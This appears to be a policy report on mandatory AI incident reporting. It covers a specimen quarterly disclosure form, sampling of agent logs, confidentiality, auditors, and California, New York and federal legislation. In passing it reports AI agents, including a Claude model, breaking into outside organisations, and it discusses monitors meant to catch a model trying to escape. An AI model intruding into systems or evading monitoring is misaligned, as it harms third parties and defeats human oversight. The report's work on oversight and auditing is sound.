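| 10. Corrections to earlier forms | Old and new figures | Since the previous form | Regulator and public |

Fields 7 and 9 adapt questions from Charnock and colleagues, and field 8 follows a recommendation that California's government published in November. Fields 2 and 4 serve the same purpose as miles driven and crashes in robotaxi reports.

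In Field 4, companies count events in the quarter they discover them and give the date each one happened, because they often find incidents late. Anthropic discovered in July 2026 that a Claude model had broken into an outside organisation in April. It would report that event once, in its third-quarter figures, with an April date. If a company often reported events from earlier quarters, officials could see how slowly it detects problems. Field 10 is for mistakes, such as miscounted hours.

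The random check in field 6 covers events that monitors miss. Bommasani and colleagues recommend sampling because a count of detected violations leaves out the undetected ones. Social-media companies already review random posts to estimate how much hate speech is on their platforms. Suppose a company randomly checks 10,000 of 2 million agent sessions and finds 5 violations. The best estimate for all the sessions is 1,000 violations, with a plausible range of roughly 300 to 2,300.

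Sampling works poorly for rare events. Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had broken into outside organisations. A random sample of 10,000 runs would have had about a 64% chance of missing all six. To find events that rare, a company has to search all its logs for warning signs, as Anthropic did.

The form leaves out training data, energy use and most test results, which belong in a report on each new model. It also can't replace a written risk assessment. Officials need to read a company's full reasoning for believing that its monitors would catch a model trying to escape, and ten numbers can't convey that.

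### What the public should see

Developers have good reasons to keep some of this information from rivals and attackers. Charnock and colleagues argue that a company can usually safely describe the training methods that shape a model's behaviour, but that a detailed description of the safeguards that catch violations could help an attacker or a misbehaving model get past them. They suggest that companies publish a general account and give the details to regulators or trusted evaluators.

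The specimen form applies the same idea to numbers. A company can publish "monitors covered 80% of agent hours" without telling an attacker where the other 20% is, but a list of the unmonitored systems would reveal that, so it should go only to the regulator. The form keeps field 9 confidential because one long run could reveal a new kind of project, and field 6 because companies may check their logs less carefully if they have to publish what they find.

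Field 8 is the hardest to place. Charnock and colleagues warn that if a company reveals a large shift of computing towards internal research, its rivals may speed up their own shift. Publishing a range, or waiting a few months, would reduce that risk but make the figure less useful to readers. If the published range were 10–25%, for example, readers would not see a company's share rise from 11% to 24% in one quarter.

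Complete confidentiality would prevent the kind of public comparison that seems to have led US industrial sites to cut their emissions. A regulator could also misread or ignore the reports without outsiders knowing.

Someone also has to judge whether a company's redactions are justified, and SB 53 leaves that to the developers. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed a stronger check. According to *SB 813* (2026), a California bill analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the proposal would have an independent evaluator read the company's full risk report and publish a review, including an opinion on whether the redactions were appropriate and whether they mattered. The evaluator would have to keep commercial secrets but could otherwise publish criticism freely.

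Companies also worry that their reports will become evidence against them, as happened when California cited OpenAI's October disclosure in its lawsuit. Kolt and colleagues suggest a "safe harbour", a rule protecting companies from legal liability that arises from reporting. If the rule is too broad, a company could escape responsibility for an attack by reporting it. A narrower rule could stop the state from using the report itself in court but still let it investigate the event. Kolt and colleagues would also punish companies that misreport, deliberately or through negligence, so an honest report would be the safer choice.

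### Which companies should have to report

Reporting takes staff time that a company could spend on something else. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, objected that SB 53 would make developers put significant resources into hypothetical risks instead of "actual, demonstrable harms", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025). The objection is less persuasive now that agents have broken into real organisations, but it still applies to long written assessments of remote dangers.

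Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups, objects mostly to rules that differ between states or burden small companies. According to The San Francisco Standard's *Newsom signs AI safety law opposed by Meta, Google, OpenAI* (2025), the firm's head of government affairs, Collin McCune, thought SB 53 had some thoughtful provisions but saw the "biggest danger" in the precedent for states, instead of Congress, to lead on AI regulation. He also warned that regulating how companies develop AI could squeeze out start-ups and entrench the biggest firms.

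The arithmetic supports the worry that reporting would burden start-ups more than large companies. A system that costs $500,000 a year would take 0.1% of revenue at a company that brings in $500 million and 10% at one that brings in $5 million. Charnock and colleagues didn't estimate the cost of their proposal, but they expect most of it to come at the start, when a company has to list all the models it uses internally.

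Very few small companies can afford to train a model above SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations. A chip that performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second would need about 69 million hours to complete that many, which at $2 an hour would cost nearly $140 million. At a threshold of 10^25, the cost falls to about $14 million, which a well-funded start-up can pay. Lowering the threshold to cover a larger number of capable models therefore makes a separate exemption for small companies more important.

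Anthropic proposed such an exemption in July 2025, when it suggested covering only the largest developers, with cut-offs such as $100 million in yearly revenue or $1 billion in yearly spending on research or equipment. Its 2026 proposal for a lower compute threshold also has a $500 million revenue cut-off. These cut-offs address most of the argument about start-ups, but not McCune's objection to state laws.

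A small company can still have a serious incident. It could file a shorter form with only fields 1 and 4, so that the industry's totals include its models and incidents. This would take a few hours a quarter, or longer if it had something to report.

### Can a government make companies speak?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to make companies speak as well as its power to silence them. According to Bommasani and colleagues, the Supreme Court has used several tests for compulsory disclosure, but each requires the government to show that the rule suits a sufficiently important goal. Courts usually apply a lenient test to rules that make companies state plain facts about their own products, but they may apply a much stricter one to rules that make companies give opinions on disputed subjects.

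*X Corp. v. Bonta* shows how the First Amendment can limit compulsory reports. A 2022 California law, AB 587, required large social-media companies to report to the attorney general twice a year. Among other things, they had to state whether and how they defined hate speech, extremism, disinformation, harassment and foreign political interference. The social-media company X sued. In September 2024, the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court ruled that the provisions on these categories probably violated the First Amendment. It reasoned that they made companies express views on politically contentious categories and went further than necessary to make moderation more transparent. In a February 2025 settlement, California agreed not to enforce them.

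The Ninth Circuit has treated two California climate laws differently. SB 261 requires companies with more than $500 million in revenue that do business in the state to publish a report every two years on their financial risks from climate change. SB 253 requires those with more than $1 billion to publish their greenhouse gas emissions. The US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups challenged both laws, and a district judge refused to block either. On 18 November 2025, six weeks before the first risk reports were due, the Ninth Circuit blocked SB 261 during the appeal but left SB 253 in force. It heard arguments in January 2026.

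The November order gave no detailed reasons, and an injunction of this kind lasts only until the court decides the appeal. It therefore didn't settle whether SB 261 is constitutional. But the court blocked a law that asks companies to discuss their risks and left alone one that asks mainly for quantities, which fits the reasoning in *X Corp.*

By that reasoning, most of the specimen form should be fairly safe from legal challenge, because agent hours, percentages of code changes and numbers of break-ins are facts about a company's own operations. A duty to publish an opinion on how likely a model is to cause a catastrophe is more open to challenge, because experts disagree about such risks. SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, so a challenger would probably start there. The state could reply that preventing mass casualties is a more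 important goal than explaining how a website moderates posts.

Even a form that asks for numbers can lead to disputes over definitions. A company might object to counting an event as a "loss of control" if it believes the phrase implies something misleading about its model. Asking how many times an agent entered an outside system without permission would get similar information with less to argue about. Such specific wording also makes the figures comparable and the form easier to defend in court.

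### Who checks the answers?

A company can complete every field on time and still give officials false or useless figures. Tech Policy Press' *Constructing Transparency Reporting for AI Foundation Models*, commenting on the 2024 design, argues that outsiders could rarely verify the figures in social-media reports and will have the same trouble with AI unless a law requires audits or independent access.

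California has started to create a profession of AI auditors. In September 2026, Governor Newsom signed SB 813, which covers standards and specialist verifiers, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets rules for their independence (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight*, 2026). Neither law imposes a general duty on frontier developers to be audited, as Illinois will from 2028.

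The July version of SB 813 had two levels of standards, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The minimum standard, which ordinary registered auditors could check, would test whether an AI system complies with state law. The advanced standard would test whether it does substantially better than the law requires, and was meant for "independent verification organisations", auditors that had shown greater expertise. A seven-member commission would write the standards, review them every year, and set procedures for suspending auditors who misrepresented their findings or had conflicts of interest.

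The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven commissioners could know enough about every field that uses AI, from hospitals to banks. The committee's analysis suggested adding staff to the commission or using working groups. The objection is weaker for frontier developers, because a standard for checking their incident counts doesn't need to cover hospitals.

Audits can also become box-ticking, and an audit that checks only whether a company filed its form would add little. To check the numbers, the auditor would have to recalculate some of them from the company's logs. If an auditor picks 60 of the blocked attempts in field 5 at random and finds all 60 correctly classified, the error rate across all of them is probably below 5%. The auditor would also need to look for events the company left out, which requires much wider access.

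The auditor's independence matters as much as the method. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure to maintain good relationships with the [AI] labs", according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. METR needs companies' permission for much of its work, and a company that disliked a result could refuse access next time. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its first comparison of internal risks across companies.

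California won't have the new system ready for the first year of combined reports. In September, Newsom ordered officials to publish the criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027 and complete key work on the auditor registry by 1 December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026).

### What California's November report proposes

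The September order also asked a group of experts to recommend changes to state law within two months. One of the four, Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University, had worked with Kolt on the 2024 reporting proposal. The result, which the state published on 18 November, would change both the content and the timing of companies' reports. According to CalMatters, it recommends that:

- developers report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, and report more kinds of incident;
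- developers disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development;
- the state license auditors and consider assigning them to companies, so that companies don't choose their own.

The last recommendation responds to the pressure Saurous described. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the report would also have the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and let it cap the use of AI to design more powerful AI. Officials couldn't enforce a cap without the computing figures, so companies may fight harder over how to define those figures than over the duty to disclose them.

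Defining which uses of agents count as automating AI research will be difficult, because staff at an AI company use agents to write training code, fix the website and summarise meetings, often with the same model. A strict definition might count only agents that design or run experiments on new models, while a broad one might count everything that makes researchers faster. If each company chose its own definition, a careful company that counted everything would appear to be automating research faster than rivals that counted less.

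A 48-hour deadline would let officials warn other possible victims sooner, but the first reports would contain more mistakes. OpenAI needed more than a month to publish a full account of the attack on Hugging Face. California should therefore pair the shorter deadline with follow-up reports, as the EU does, and base its yearly totals on the final versions. Totals based on first reports would include false alarms, as the federal data on robotaxi crashes did.

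The recommendations have no legal force yet. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly to put "full incident reporting" into law. Anthropic welcomed the report's ideas on independent evaluation.

### Sharing reports between states

From January 2027, a developer will face different deadlines in New York and California for the same incident. New York requires a report within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). If a developer discovers an incident on 1 March, and both deadlines run from that day, it will have to report to New York by 4 March and to California by 16 March. The November recommendation would move the California deadline to 3 March.

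States could reduce the difference by sharing reports over the financial regulators' platform, as Narayan proposes. This would suit New York because its AI office is part of its Department of Financial Services. With access to each other's files, officials could warn each other early and remove duplicates before publishing totals. A shared incident number, like the one on federal crash reports, would make duplicates easy to find.

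California could share its incident reports this way, but SB 53 may not let it share the quarterly summaries of internal use. New York also requires confidential quarterly summaries, according to Charnock and colleagues. Officials in the two states may therefore be unable to compare their reports on the same company for the same quarter.

New York has also opened a portal where large developers must register by 1 January, so officials will know which companies should be reporting. A second New York bill, RAISE Act 2.0, would let regulators look more closely at how companies develop models and require audits by state-licensed auditors, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026).

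### Federal bills and pre-emption

A federal law could replace the states' separate reports with one form. It could also block better state rules, because Congress can override, or pre-empt, state laws on the same subject. Two House bills from 2026 would require reports.

Rep. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the simpler one, the AI Incident Reporting Act, in June. Developers would have seven days to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Commerce Department, which would have to pass the most serious to congressional leaders within 48 hours, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). The department would decide which models to cover. Including dangerous capabilities in incident reports is unusual but useful, because a developer could have to report a model before it harmed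 anyone.

The FRONTIER Act, by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, is broader. Under the July version, as summarised in *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026), large developers would publish safety frameworks and report incidents, and state attorneys general could choose to receive the incident reports. The very largest developers would hire licensed auditors. An earlier draft required an audit every six months, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026). It also required the federal regulator to regularly publish summaries of the auditors' combined findings, which neither SB 53 nor the EU's rules require.

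As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from adding "new substantive obligations" on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan proposed "floor preemption" instead, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The federal law would then override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. Trahan's version would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audits for AI that helps build new AI. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte hasn't agreed to these changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him.

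A federal floor can lead to disputes over which law is "more protective". For example, a state might require reports within 48 hours but only when someone is hurt, while the federal law allows seven days but covers every loss of control. Congress could avoid some of these disputes by requiring a common federal form and letting states add fields or shorten deadlines. Researchers could then combine the figures from the common form for the whole country, whatever each state added.

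Technology companies would prefer a single national rule. Their trade group CCIA estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue expected from faster use of AI, and that the estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions. The figure covers state AI laws of every kind, so it doesn't measure the cost of safety reports.

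For now, no federal statute overrides the frontier AI laws in California, New York or Illinois. The Trump administration has tried other ways to limit state AI laws. A December 2025 executive order created a task force to challenge them in court and withheld some broadband funds from states whose laws the administration considers onerous. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a policy statement that would treat some state laws as pre-empted. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to pre-empt state laws.

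Disclosure and outside audits may be the easiest parts of a federal law to pass. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Rep. Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, sees support for both measures among large developers and safety advocates. Democrats will control both chambers from January, but any bill that hasn't passed by then will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.
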